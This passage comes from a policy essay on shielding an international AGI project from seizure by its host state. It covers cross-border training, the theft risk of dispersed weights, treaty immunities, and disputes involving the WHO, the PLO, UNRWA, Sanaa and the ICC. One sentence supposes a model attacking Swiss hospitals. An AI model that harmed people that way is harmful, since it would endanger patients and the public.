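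*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 also distinguished knowledge from facilities. It said that a rival with all of America's theoretical knowledge might save a year or so, or no significant time at all, because the rival would still need a programme lasting many years. People learned much of the know-how only by making the weapons. The same is probably true of large training runs, although AI researchers often change employers and take what they know with them.

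A state can order a company to work for it more easily than it can make a researcher think hard. The Defense Production Act expressly excludes employment contracts, so American engineers could resign. A government could offer them large sums, appeal to their patriotism, threaten to prosecute them for revealing secrets or, as China did with the founders of Manus, stop them leaving the country. But officials would find it hard to tell whether an unwilling researcher was working slowly on purpose.

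The project could keep complete research teams in several host states, each able to train a model without the others. If one host seized its site, the rest of the project could carry on. The consultants wanted the Authority to recruit internationally for a related reason, to give member nations a closer connection with it. Keeping several complete teams would require an AI company to duplicate some of its scarcest staff, share secrets with more people and find researchers willing to move. A research group in Seoul would also need to make real decisions, because a branch office that follows instructions from California would not learn enough to continue alone.

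### How a site abroad becomes leverage

A site abroad can survive a seizure and also make the seized part less useful, as happened in the Nexperia dispute. Nexperia made wafers, the silicon discs that carry unfinished chips, mainly in Europe, but about 70% of the chips from its European factories went to China for packaging. The Dutch minister's order therefore gave him authority over the head office but not over the factory in Dongguan, China.

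China's export ban led Honda to suspend production at a plant in Mexico. The Dutch side had leverage too. In late October the head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, while the Chinese business told its employees to follow local managers. The Chinese government began to allow exports again after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, before the minister suspended his order. A court in Amsterdam had separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, and the minister's decision did not reinstate him.

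Wingtech, the owner, benefited from this pressure but did not control it. The Chinese government decided when to stop the exports and when to relax the ban, and it was negotiating with Washington on many other issues at the time. An AI project with data centres in Japan would likewise depend on the Japanese government being willing to oppose the United States on its behalf, and Japan might prefer to accept a trade concession.

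The Hamburg factory made wafers and the Dongguan factory packaged them, so neither could easily replace the other. Data centres, by contrast, can all do the same job. A state that seizes half of an AI project's data centres can still train and run models on them, only more slowly. Spreading interchangeable data centres across states therefore gives the other states a fallback but little leverage over the state that defects.

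MacAskill's choice of founding countries supplies some of the missing leverage. He includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because the chip industry depends on them, and suggests that such countries could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines to get the United States to join. They could make the same threat to deter a seizure. But installed chips would keep working for years, so an embargo would limit the state's expansion more than its use of what it had taken. The founders could also put an essential stage of the work in each country, but then any host could halt the project, even just to get a better deal for itself.

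### Training across distant sites

A dispersed project also has to make its sites work together. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips process different pieces of text, calculate how to adjust the weights and average their adjustments before the next step, which may come seconds later. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per adjustment, a full set of adjustments is eight trillion bits. A connection carrying 100 gigabits a second takes 80 seconds to send that much. If the sites exchanged adjustments after every step, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

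In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method for training a model across several sites that exchange data infrequently. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before exchanging adjustments with the others. An 80-second exchange every half hour takes less than 5% of the time, and later versions let sites continue training while they send data. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and researchers have to check that the final model is as good as one trained in the ordinary way.

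Small companies have shown that a model can be trained across borders. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, on machines in five countries on three continents. It reported a utilisation rate of 83% across continents, against 96% with machines only in the United States. In March 2026 the Templar project reported training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that took about 5 × 10²³ operations, about a fortieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

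Large companies can pay for much better connections. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,100 kilometres apart, with dedicated fibre so they could train models together. Both sites are in the United States, and companies have disclosed much less about frontier training across borders. Distance is manageable if the sites exchange adjustments to the model infrequently. A project spanning nine countries would also need undersea cables with enough capacity, and each government's permission to send the adjustments abroad.

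These limits affect the balance after a seizure. The American half of MacAskill's project could consist of a few large campuses, while the other half would be spread across eight countries from New Zealand to Germany. If frontier training lost as much speed across continents as INTELLECT-1 did, the foreign half would do about 14% less work than the American one. That loss would be tolerable, provided the eight governments agreed quickly on what to train.

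### More sites to defend

The methods that make it practical to train across distant sites usually put a complete copy of the weights at each one. Pluralis, another start-up, is developing training in which each participant holds only part of the model, but has shown it only at a far smaller scale than frontier training. Until such methods mature, a project that trains in nine countries gives nine governments, and any thief who can get into one of the sites, a chance to copy the complete weights.

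The risk of theft grows with the number of sites. If each site had a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of a theft from at least one of ten sites would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Real sites would not be equally secure, and a thief would look for the weakest. If they all ran the same flawed software, one attack might open every site, and the number of sites would matter less. The project would also need guards, vetted staff and people watching its networks in each country, any of whom could steal the weights.

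Dispersal reduces the damage from physical attacks, since a drone that disables one data centre leaves the others running. But it increases the risk of theft, because a thief needs to succeed at only one site. MacAskill wants to keep the weights from states outside the project because they might build more advanced systems unsafely, and Bostrom's qualification about security reflects a similar concern. The project could send readable weights to only two or three foreign sites and use the others for work that does not need them, such as preparing training data. After a seizure, the hosts of those other sites could fall back on their chips but would not have the model.

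## What host agreements forbid a host state to do

A treaty can protect data centres without moving them. In a host agreement, a state promises not to use certain powers against an international organisation on its soil, such as the power to search its offices or prosecute its staff for their work. Police can still physically enter a protected building, but doing so breaches the treaty and gives the organisation's other members grounds to object.

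The basic text is the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946), which binds every country that has joined it. The 1947 Headquarters Agreement between the UN and the United States adds rules for the New York site. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, relies in Switzerland on the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955).

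Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which MacAskill models his project, had its headquarters in Washington. Its founding treaty took effect in February 1973, but its host agreement with the United States did not come until 24 November 1976, according to a later protocol published by Overheid.nl (1983). Until then it relied mainly on a 1945 American statute, under which President Nixon had given it some immunities. An AI project could face a similar gap between its founding and its full protection.

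### Buildings, property and files

An organisation needs *legal personality* before it can own the property that the other clauses protect. Intelsat had none under its interim agreements of 1964, so its members owned the satellites jointly. The 1946 convention gives the UN the capacity to make contracts, hold property and sue. A treaty organisation also has no home state as a company does, so no single parliament can dissolve it or change the rules for choosing its directors.

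*Inviolability* bars the host's officials from entering without permission. Swiss officials need the express consent of CERN's director-general or an authorised representative to enter its land or buildings. When CERN needed new land for a larger accelerator, its *Échange de lettres* (1973) confirmed that this rule covered its enclosed premises and land and its underground installations. The land above a tunnel is therefore unprotected unless CERN encloses it. An AI campus would have a similar problem with the substations, water pipes and fibre cables outside its fence, many of which would belong to other companies.

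The property clause addresses seizure most directly. It makes UN property immune from "search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other form of interference", whether by officials, courts or legislators. The immunity applies wherever the property is and whoever holds it, so it covers UN files on a rented server. But it binds only states that have accepted it. A project with data centres in nine countries would need all nine to sign, as Intelsat's members could do through their protocol. CERN, whose site crosses the French-Swiss border, has an agreement with each country. According to the French Senate, each state's authorities generally keep their powers over the part of the site on their own soil.

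Archives have separate protection. Under the 1946 convention, all documents that the UN owns or holds are inviolable. The Intelsat protocol includes optical and magnetic recordings, which would probably cover model weights on a disk. A new treaty should still name weights, keys and training code, because a government that wanted them would argue that they were not documents.

Immunity from legal process stops a judge from ordering the organisation to hand something over. In exchange, organisations normally promise to settle disputes with private parties another way, usually by arbitration, as vLex's *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* explains.

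Under the Headquarters Agreement, American law still applies on the UN site except where the agreement or the 1946 convention provides otherwise. The host can make safety rules, but its inspectors cannot enter without the organisation's consent. CERN lists a separate agreement with France and Switzerland on radiation protection and the safety of its facilities. An AI project could sign a similar agreement on dangerous models, which would answer some of the critics who want licensing and independent testing.

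### Staff and communications

UN staff are immune from legal process for what they say and do in their official capacity, and CERN's staff have the same protection in Switzerland. A local court therefore could not try an engineer for refusing, on the organisation's instructions, to reveal a key, though it could still try that engineer for drunk driving. Under the 1946 convention, only the Secretary-General and the assistant secretaries-general have the wider immunity of diplomats.

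Switzerland must also help CERN's staff enter, leave and stay in the country, whatever their nationality. On paper, a clause like this would forbid the travel ban that China reportedly placed on the founders of Manus. The United States gives UN officials weaker protection. According to a United Nations paper on the draft Headquarters Agreement, section 13 let the United States require them to leave. In the final text, this power applies to people who abuse their right of residence through activities outside their official duties.

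Hosts give up much less power over their own citizens. A United Nations committee report records that in 1946 the American delegate made reservations to the clauses exempting staff from income tax and national service, because he would not extend those exemptions to Americans. The United States kept these reservations when it joined the convention in 1970. The CERN agreement exempts foreign staff from Swiss national service, but CERN and the Swiss government must agree on a short list of Swiss employees to excuse. If Switzerland mobilises, the director-general can only ask for other Swiss employees to have their call-up postponed.

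A government could therefore conscript an engineer and then give orders it could not give while the engineer worked for the organisation. The risk would be minor for a project with staff from thirty countries, but serious for a project in California whose researchers were mostly American.

The communications clauses are useful for AI. The UN may use codes, which amounts to a right to encrypt, and may send material by courier or in sealed bags. Governments may not censor its official messages. The convention also exempts articles that the UN imports or exports for official use from trade prohibitions and restrictions. An AI organisation with the same clause could argue that it needed no export licence to send its weights to its own data centre abroad. The drafters in 1946 were probably thinking of office equipment, so here too a new treaty should mention weights and chips by name.

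### Who can lift the protection

The UN and CERN arrangements differ more over who can waive or end the immunities than over the immunities themselves.

| Question | UN in New York | CERN in Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Who can let the police in? | The Secretary-General | The director-general or an authorised representative |
| Who can waive a staff member's immunity? | The Secretary-General, or the Security Council in the Secretary-General's own case | The director-general, or CERN's council in the director-general's own case |
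| Must the host protect the site? | Yes, with due diligence against intruders and nearby disturbances | No express duty |
| Who settles disputes with the host? | Three arbitrators, who may have to consider an opinion from the International Court of Justice | A tribunal of three |
| Can the host end the agreement? | Only if the UN moves its seat out of the country | Yes, with two years' notice if talks on revising it fail |

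Both agreements allow one person to admit the police. That person usually lives in the host country, perhaps with a family, and the host may be able to frighten or bribe them. A director can also consent in good faith to a search that turns out to be the start of a takeover. The founders of an AI project could instead require the consent of a council on which other states hold a majority, but this would slow the response to a fire or a break-in.

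The CERN tribunal also has a weakness, because nobody can fill the seat of a party that fails to appoint its own member. Switzerland and CERN each appoint one member, and those two choose a president. If they cannot agree, the president of the International Court of Justice chooses for them. The agreement requires the tribunal to exist from the start, but a host could still leave a later vacancy open. An AI organisation could not simply copy the UN's route to the International Court either, because only states can sue there, and only UN bodies and agencies with the UN's authorisation can ask for an advisory opinion.

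With two years' notice, CERN could plan an orderly withdrawal. An AI project could copy its weights abroad in that time, but it might struggle to find the power and buildings to replace a large campus. A host that intended to seize the project would also be unlikely to wait two years.

### The security reservation

Article 26 of the CERN agreement preserves Switzerland's right to take all useful precautions for its own security, whatever the other articles provide. The clause could therefore override the inviolability of CERN's buildings, files and property. Many Swiss host agreements contain similar clauses.

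If the government decides to use the security clause, it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances permit so that they can agree on measures to protect CERN's interests. CERN can also take a dispute over the clause to the tribunal, because the agreement makes no exception for security disputes. The American model investment treaty constrains the state less, since it lets the state largely judge its own security needs.

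The tribunal could ask whether a measure was really a precaution. Cutting the power to a model that was attacking Swiss hospitals would surely count as one, but giving the model to the Swiss army would be much harder to describe that way. It would be more difficult to judge a government that occupied the site to keep out foreign thieves and then stayed. The arbitrators might take months to decide, and by then the army could have copied the weights.

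The security exception in Article 26 probably does CERN little harm, because Switzerland has few reasons to fear a physics laboratory or want to take it over. But almost everything an AGI project did could affect national security, so the same exception might let the host do most of what the agreement otherwise forbids. A better clause would limit what the host could do in an emergency. For example, it might let the host cut the power for three days but never let it copy or run the model.

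When the US Congress approved the UN Headquarters Agreement, it declared that nothing in the agreement weakened the country's right to protect its security and to control the entry of foreigners beyond the UN site and its surroundings. By 1953 American officials were claiming that they could bar people from reaching the UN on security grounds. In the memo *Status of Headquarters* (1953), the head of the UN's legal department warned Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld against accepting this claim. He argued that if the United States could cancel the right of access for security reasons, it could cancel any other right in the agreement on similar grounds.

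### Who can get a host agreement

Governments normally grant these immunities to organisations that other governments have created. UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988) notes that two UN conventions, from 1946 and 1947, often serve as models when a state invites a new intergovernmental organisation to settle on its territory. A company such as OpenAI has no comparable way to obtain these immunities, even if its shareholders come from many countries.

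One exception is the International Committee of the Red Cross, a private association under Swiss law that received a host agreement from Switzerland in 1993, though it also has duties under the Geneva Conventions. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks from Basel, is closer to an AI company because it is limited by shares and had private shareholders until 2001. Its 1930 charter, which several governments agreed to by treaty, protects its property from expropriation, requisition and seizure in peace and war. An AGI company could therefore have both investors and treaty immunities if enough governments wanted it to. Bostrom suggests that such a company could start under ordinary corporate law and have its status strengthened by treaty later.

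An AI project has three ways to get some of this protection.

*Becoming a treaty organisation* gives the most protection. The project's assets would become the organisation's property, and its staff would become international officials. The project would still depend on outside suppliers, and existing investors would have to give up or exchange their shares. The change could also take a long time. Forethought dates the start of negotiations on Intelsat's permanent treaty to 1969, and the host agreement came into force more than seven years later. The interim agreements took only about two years, a more encouraging precedent for a project that must move quickly.

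*Being owned by a treaty organisation* protects the shares but probably not the company. The host could not confiscate the organisation's stake, but it could search the company's offices, requisition its servers and give orders to its directors. The owner would object that this interfered with its investment, but the International Court of Justice weakened that kind of argument in the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, when it held that harm to a company does not in itself violate its shareholders' rights. That case was about which state could bring a claim, so it does not prevent a well-drafted treaty from extending the immunities to subsidiaries.

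Host agreements leave the largest gap for companies working under contract to a treaty organisation, and MacAskill's plan depends on hiring existing companies this way to build the AI. Intelsat used this arrangement for its first 15 years. COMSAT, a private American company, managed the system and contracted out the development work, and the American president appointed three of COMSAT's 15 directors. Firms working at CERN also remain under national law, even on its site. The Swiss Federal Council asked parliament to approve an agreement with France and CERN on which country's law applies to certain service companies there.

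If the treaty protected the organisation's property whoever held it, the weights would keep their immunity on a contractor's machines, though the machines would have none. The American government could use the Defense Production Act to make the contractor put official work first, which would tie up the machines. It could also order the contractor's engineers to copy the weights. That order would breach the treaty, but the engineers would have no immunity from prosecution if they refused. The organisation could appoint a few leading researchers as *experts on mission*, whom the 1946 convention protects from arrest, but appointing several thousand employees would stretch that category a long way.

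Who owns the servers therefore matters as much as the wording of the treaty. A project that wanted full protection would have to own its data centres and employ the people who ran them, and so would lose much of the speed and convenience of hiring existing companies.

### How American law can take immunities away

A host agreement also has to work in the host's own courts. The United States never joined the 1947 convention on the UN's specialised agencies. It relies heavily on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, which covers organisations that the United States has joined by treaty or with the approval of Congress, and that the president has designated by executive order. The Act protects these organisations' property from search and confiscation and makes their archives inviolable but, unlike the UN convention, it does not mention requisition or expropriation.

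The president can also withdraw any of these immunities because of what the organisation does, or revoke its designation for abuse "or for any other reason". An AI project that relied on the Act alone could therefore lose its protection by presidential order on the day of the seizure.

The Act gives organisations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. Lower courts long disagreed about whether this meant the almost complete immunity that governments had in 1945 or the narrower immunity they have now. In Jam v. IFC in 2019, the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that it meant the narrower immunity, which does not cover many lawsuits about commercial activity. Indian farmers and fishermen had sued the International Finance Corporation, a World Bank body that lends to companies, over pollution from a coal-fired power plant it had helped to finance. They still lost later,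 because lower courts found that their case concerned conduct in India.

An organisation that sold access to an AI model would do business constantly, so the ruling would expose it to far more lawsuits than it would a laboratory like CERN. Customers could sue, and the American government might try to. The ruling did not affect the Act's separate ban on search and confiscation. Chief Justice John Roberts also noted that an organisation's founding treaty can grant wider immunity than the Act, as the 1946 convention does for the UN.

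Founders should therefore put the immunities in a treaty that American courts can apply directly. A president could not then cancel them just by revoking a designation under the 1945 Act. But Congress could still pass a law that conflicted with the treaty. If American courts could not reconcile the two, they would apply the new law because it came later, although the United States would still be breaking its promise to the other states.

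### The four acts of seizure

A host state that occupied the data centres would breach the rules on premises and property, provided the organisation owned or controlled the site. The other members would find out quickly and could cite a specific clause in protest. A host that used the security reservation would at least have to explain what it was taking precautions against.

Secretly copying the weights is equally illegal, but the treaty does not help detect it. Inviolability can also help the thief a little. If the host's intelligence service has an insider at the organisation, the organisation may be unable to call in the local police without alerting the host government, so it would need its own investigators.

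A host could not lawfully order the organisation to build weapons or alter its model, because the ban on "any other form of interference" would cover the order. It could still conscript its own citizens and give orders to unprotected contractors. It could also offer the staff better jobs, and no treaty can prevent a researcher from resigning to take one.

The same ban would cover an order to shut the project down, but a host can achieve much the same result in other ways. The export directive that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 bound Anthropic directly. If the organisation were immune, a government could instead forbid its own citizens and companies to buy the service, or order the power company to disconnect the site. The Headquarters Agreement gives the UN some protection against disconnection. If the UN's electricity or water supply is at risk, American authorities must treat its needs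 as equal in importance to those of essential government agencies. In a shortage, keeping that promise to a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city would demand far more of the host than keeping it to an office tower in Manhattan.

### Spies with immunity

These protections are partly why Bostrom doubts that an international project could keep its secrets. He worries that its staff might steal ideas, code or unsafe models, which he says is not a problem in fundamental physics. In his own scheme, the American government could insist on vetting a company's technical staff, whereas a host that had promised to admit anyone the organisation appointed would have less say over who worked there.

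The objection is weaker for ordinary staff than it may sound. Stealing weights for a foreign government is not part of anyone's official duties, so an engineer who did so would not normally be immune. The head of the organisation must also waive immunity if it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation. But the police would still need permission to enter the site and examine the computer logs, and the delay would help a thief who had already sent the weights abroad.

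Delegates from member states pose a greater danger. Under the 1946 convention, the host may not arrest them or seize their personal baggage while they are on official business. Their papers are inviolable, and they may use sealed bags, which could easily hold a hard drive containing the weights. Only the state that sent a delegate can waive these immunities, and that state may have ordered the theft.

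The project could address much of this danger with its own rules. Delegates need to attend meetings and read reports, but they do not need to enter the rooms where the weights are. Because these immunities restrain the host's officials, the organisation could still require everyone, including delegates and the director, to be searched by its own guards before entering. It would also have to vet its own staff, and the member states would have to trust vetters they had not chosen.

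## How immunities have held when a state turned against them

No state has yet tried to take over an AI project protected by treaty immunities, so the best evidence comes from disputes over other international organisations. A UN health office in Egypt and a Palestinian office in New York survived attempts to close or move them. In Jerusalem and Sanaa, the authorities entered UN buildings despite the treaty protecting them. The American sanctions on the International Criminal Court are a different problem, because the Netherlands hosts the court and the United States never promised it immunity.

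### Egypt and the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) had its eastern Mediterranean office in Alexandria. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, other Arab governments wanted to move the office to Amman, Jordan, to isolate Egypt, but Egypt, as host, wanted it to stay. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Arabs Defeated Again at W.H.O* reports a Saudi claim that 19 of the region's 23 countries could not use the office because they had no diplomatic relations with Egypt.

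Section 37 of the 1951 host agreement let either side request a revision and, if a year of talks failed, end the agreement with two years' notice. The members disagreed about whether this covered moving the office. In May 1980 the WHO's assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which is normally not binding, and the court answered seven months later by twelve votes to one. According to the court's summary of *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980), the judges did not settle what section 37 meant, but held that a host and an organisation owe each other cooperation and good faith in any case. Egypt and the WHO had to consult about the conditions of a move and negotiate an orderly transfer, and whichever side wanted the move had to give reasonable notice. The judges left the length of the notice to the parties.

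The office stayed in Egypt, but not only because of the court. The WHO's secretariat opposed the move, which would have cost about $30 million. The United States had also warned that it would consider leaving the WHO if the organisation acted against Egypt, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *W.H.O. Delays Actions on Arab Demands*.

The duty to give notice means that a host could not lawfully evict an AI organisation overnight. But the organisation would also have to give notice if it wanted to leave because it feared its host, and that might prompt the host to act first. The court was discussing the transfer of an office, so its reasoning probably wouldn't stop an organisation from keeping a second copy of its weights abroad from the start.

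### The PLO's office in New York

In 1974 the UN General Assembly invited the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to take part as an observer, and the PLO opened an office in New York, outside the UN site. In December 1987 Congress passed the Anti-Terrorism Act, which banned PLO offices in the United States. President Reagan signed it on 22 December, and it was to take effect 90 days later.

The Headquarters Agreement obliges the United States to let people invited by the UN reach the UN and stay in the country for their work there. The State Department itself told Congress that closing the office would break this obligation. Under the agreement's arbitration clause, the secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, chose an arbitrator in February 1988, but the United States never chose one, and nobody else had the power to do so on its behalf.

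On 2 March the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate. The vote was 143 to none, according to vLex, and the United States did not take part. The judges sped up their procedure and unanimously answered yes on 26 April. *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* (International Court of Justice, 1988) reports that the American government had already told the UN it was acting "irrespective of any obligations" under the agreement. The United States still did not arbitrate after the opinion.

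An American judge kept the PLO's UN office open. The Justice Department sued the PLO on the day the Act took effect and promised not to close the office while the case was pending. Edmund Palmieri, the district judge, refused to order arbitration because he thought it was up to the president to decide how the country honours its treaties. He then ruled that the Act did not apply to the office, because a later law overrides a treaty in American courts only if Congress clearly meant it to.

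Palmieri found no such clear intention. In his ruling, which the UN reprinted in its *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country*, he noted that the Act mentioned neither the UN office nor the Headquarters Agreement. Congress had banned PLO offices "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary", but elsewhere in the same legislation it referred to American law "including any treaty". Most supporters of the Act who discussed the treaty had denied any conflict.

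He ruled on 29 June, and on 29 August the government announced that it would not appeal, citing foreign-policy reasons that included the country's role as host to the UN. The office stayed open throughout the dispute, which lasted about eight months from Reagan's signature.

The ruling also shows how Congress could write a law that would survive a similar challenge. Palmieri described a precedent from the 1880s, in which the Supreme Court narrowly interpreted a law against Chinese labourers to avoid breaking a treaty with China. Congress rewrote the law four years later, and the court then applied the new version. A Congress that wanted to take over an AI organisation could name, in the law itself, the treaty it was overriding.

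In the next dispute, the United States kept Yasser Arafat, the PLO's leader, out of New York by refusing him a visa on security grounds in November 1988. The General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva within weeks so that he could speak. An AI project cannot move a large data centre that quickly.

### UNRWA in East Jerusalem

UNRWA is the UN agency that provides schools, clinics and aid to Palestinian refugees. Israel accuses it of bias and of employing members of Hamas. The UN denies the broader charge, but UNRWA dismissed nine employees after finding evidence that they were involved in the attack of 7 October 2023. In late 2024 the Israeli parliament banned the agency from operating in what Israel regards as its territory, including East Jerusalem, which most other governments regard as occupied.

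The 1946 UN convention, which Israel joined in 1949, bans entering UN premises and interfering with UN property. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on Israel's obligations. Ten months later, the court held by ten votes to one that Israel had to respect UNRWA's premises and property, according to the press release on its *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025). Israel's foreign ministry replied that it "categorically rejects" the opinion, as UN News' *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2025) reports.

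Two months later the Israeli parliament went further and banned the supply of water and electricity to UNRWA's properties and allowed the state to reclaim the land under its East Jerusalem compounds, according to News Ghana's *Israel Demolishes UNRWA Headquarters in East Jerusalem After Legislative Ban*. On 20 January 2026 Israeli crews began demolishing the agency's headquarters there. The Los Angeles Times' *Israeli crews target U.N. facilities for Palestinian refugees in east Jerusalem* (2026) reports that UNRWA's staff had not worked in the building for almost a year, but that Israeli forces removed its private guards and confiscated devices.

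On 25 August Israeli forces took over an UNRWA training centre in the Qalandia area. The National's *Israel swoops on UNRWA training centre in East Jerusalem* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave the order. A senior UNRWA official called the centre the agency's last major facility in the city (Middle East Monitor's *Israel seized refugee agency’s last major facility in Jerusalem* (2026)). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wrote to Netanyahu that this was the fifth unauthorised entry since May and that the dispute could go to the International Court of Justice. *UN threatens to sue Israel over seizure of UNRWA facility in Jerusalem* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes this as a possible lawsuit, but the convention provides for another advisory opinion, which both sides have agreed in advance to accept as decisive.

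Israel has based its legal arguments mostly on the ownership and use of the sites. It says the state owns the site of the demolished headquarters and the UN had stopped working there, so the immunity had lapsed. It says the Jewish National Fund has owned the Qalandia plot since 1937, whereas UNRWA says Jordan gave it the use of the site in 1952. Jerusalem's municipality also disputes that it took over UNRWA's facilities in Shuafat, a case that The Jerusalem Post's *UNRWA accuses Jerusalem of seizing Shuafat facilities amid property dispute* describes as a property dispute.

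The 2025 opinion had already addressed some of this. The judges gave the greatest weight to the UN's own view of whether a building is still its premises, and said that only "the most compelling reasons" could justify ignoring it (United Nations, 2025). They also said that governments that suspected UN staff of abusing their immunity had to use the convention's procedures and could not act on their own assessment alone.

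The judges also noted that the UN needs a state's consent to operate on that state's territory. Israel has no sovereignty over the occupied territory, so it could not withhold consent there in the same way. An AI project in California or Bavaria would be on its host's own soil, so the host would have a stronger case for telling it to leave, though not for keeping its property. The project would also need clear rights to its land and a promise of electricity that a later law could not easily cancel.

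### UN staff in Sanaa

The Houthis, an armed movement, have controlled Yemen's capital, Sanaa, since 2014 but are not the country's internationally recognised government. Yemen joined the 1946 convention in the 1960s, and the UN expects whoever controls Sanaa to respect the convention's protections for its staff and premises.

The Houthis detained 13 UN employees in June 2024 and more in January 2025, accusing UN and aid workers of spying. A World Food Programme employee died in custody in February 2025. After an Israeli air strike killed the Houthi prime minister that August, Houthi forces entered UN offices in Sanaa and detained more staff. Houthi officials said that immunity did not cover espionage. In October, Houthi forces entered a UN compound and held 20 people inside. A UN official told the Associated Press that the forces had taken phones, computers and servers. By early 2026, the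 Houthis were holding more than 70 UN employees, almost all of them Yemeni citizens.

No independent court in Sanaa could order their release. The UN protested, negotiated, moved its coordinator's base to Aden and suspended work in the northern province of Saada. These steps hurt the Yemenis who depended on UN aid more than they hurt the Houthi leadership. The Houthis had largely prevailed by early 2026, nearly two years after the first of these waves of arrests.

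Local staff were the easiest people to pressure because they had families in the country and no foreign government to evacuate them. An AI organisation that gave its passwords or keys mainly to local engineers would have the same weakness. The host's police would know where those engineers lived, even if the host were a stable and much less violent democracy.

### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

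The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. It sits in The Hague under a host agreement that the Netherlands has respected. The United States is not a member. The Times of Israel's *UN chief hails ‘crucial’ ICC in face of Russian, US, Chinese criticism* says the United States has targeted the court partly because of its arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. President Trump authorised sanctions on the court's officials in February 2025, and by the end of that year his administration had imposed them on eight judges and three prosecutors.

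The sanctions freeze any property the officials have in the United States and bar Americans from providing them services. The effects reach Europe because American companies supply so much of the world's software and payment services. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account and that his British bank accounts were blocked. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. A French judge, Nicolas Guillou, described losing accounts with American companies and having a hotel booking in France cancelled. That autumn the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

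The host agreement could not help because it restrains only the Netherlands. An American judge, citing free speech, blocked the sanctions from applying to two American human-rights advocates who worked with the court, but the order did not protect the court's own officials. Neither side had clearly won by the end of 2025, when the warrants remained in force and the officials were still under sanctions.

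An AI organisation in Geneva would be more exposed to sanctions than a court. Judges can write rulings with any word processor, but a data centre needs replacement chips, security updates and large payments to suppliers every month. The organisation could keep spare parts and use several banks. It would still need its member states to promise not to enforce another country's sanctions against it, and to protect the banks and suppliers that kept dealing with it.

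### What separated the cases

| Dispute | What the government stood to gain | Independent court | Response of other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO in Alexandria | A diplomatic snub to Egypt | Advisory opinion only | The United States threatened to leave the WHO |
| PLO in New York | A symbolic closure | An American judge stopped it | 143 votes in the General Assembly |
| UNRWA in Jerusalem | Land, and the end of an agency Israel considers hostile | None stopped it | Mostly condemnation |
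| UN in Sanaa | Prisoners, equipment and suspected spies | None available | Protests and reduced aid |
| International Criminal Court | Pressure to drop warrants | Limited relief for two Americans | Support for the court, few penalties for Washington |

Immunity held best where the government had the least interest in overriding it. Closing the PLO's office would have gained the United States very little, and the State Department opposed it from the start. Israel's government and parliament wanted UNRWA gone and kept passing laws until they had the powers they needed. An AGI project would be worth far more to its host than any of these offices, so the UNRWA case is probably a better guide to its prospects than the PLO case.

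Courts mattered most when judges had room to interpret the law and the government was willing to obey them. Palmieri could save the PLO's office because Congress had been vague. The Israeli parliament left judges much less room with laws that targeted UNRWA by name. None of the international opinions forced a government to do anything it had firmly decided against.

Other states rarely did more than vote or protest. One exception, the American threat to leave the WHO, favoured the host. China's export ban in the Nexperia dispute put more pressure on the Dutch government than any member of these organisations put on a host, perhaps because China had a company and an industrial policy to defend. Governments that owned part of an AI project or depended on it might respond more forcefully than governments did for a refugee agency.

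These are patterns in five chosen cases, and the factors occur together too often to separate their effects. The cases are also famous because something went wrong. When a Swiss police officer asks CERN for permission to enter and leaves after being refused, no court records it. Hosts comply with such rules every day, so a list of disputes makes immunity look weaker than it is. The list also leaves out breaches that are still secret, which look like compliance until they are exposed. In 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the American National Security Agency had broken into the UN's video-conferencing system in New York the year before.

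### When the stolen thing is a copy

The General Assembly waited 55 days for the judges' opinion in 1988 and about ten months in 2025. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a terabyte of weights in roughly two and a quarter hours. At that speed, a government could copy the weights nearly 600 times in the 55 days the judges took to give their fastest opinion.

A late ruling can still help with parts of a project other than the model. A state can return a data centre after a year, and the chips will have lost value but still run. It can also release an engineer or withdraw an order to the staff. But returning a hard drive would not erase any copies of the model, and the state's own researchers may already have learned from it.

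The International Court of Justice has dealt with copied information at least once. In December 2013 Australian intelligence officers took documents and data from the Canberra office of a lawyer working for Timor-Leste, which was in a dispute with Australia over an undersea gas treaty. Timor-Leste sued two weeks later. In March 2014 the court ordered Australia to seal the material and all copies, and to make sure no official used it against Timor-Leste. Australia returned the documents in 2015.

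That order came much sooner than a final judgment would have, and Australia had already offered to keep the material away from the officials handling the dispute. The remedy depended on Australia keeping its word. A government that had broken a treaty to get an AGI model would be hard to trust in the same way. An AI organisation would also need one of its member states to bring the case on its behalf, and the host would need to have accepted the court's jurisdiction.

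### What an open breach is still worth

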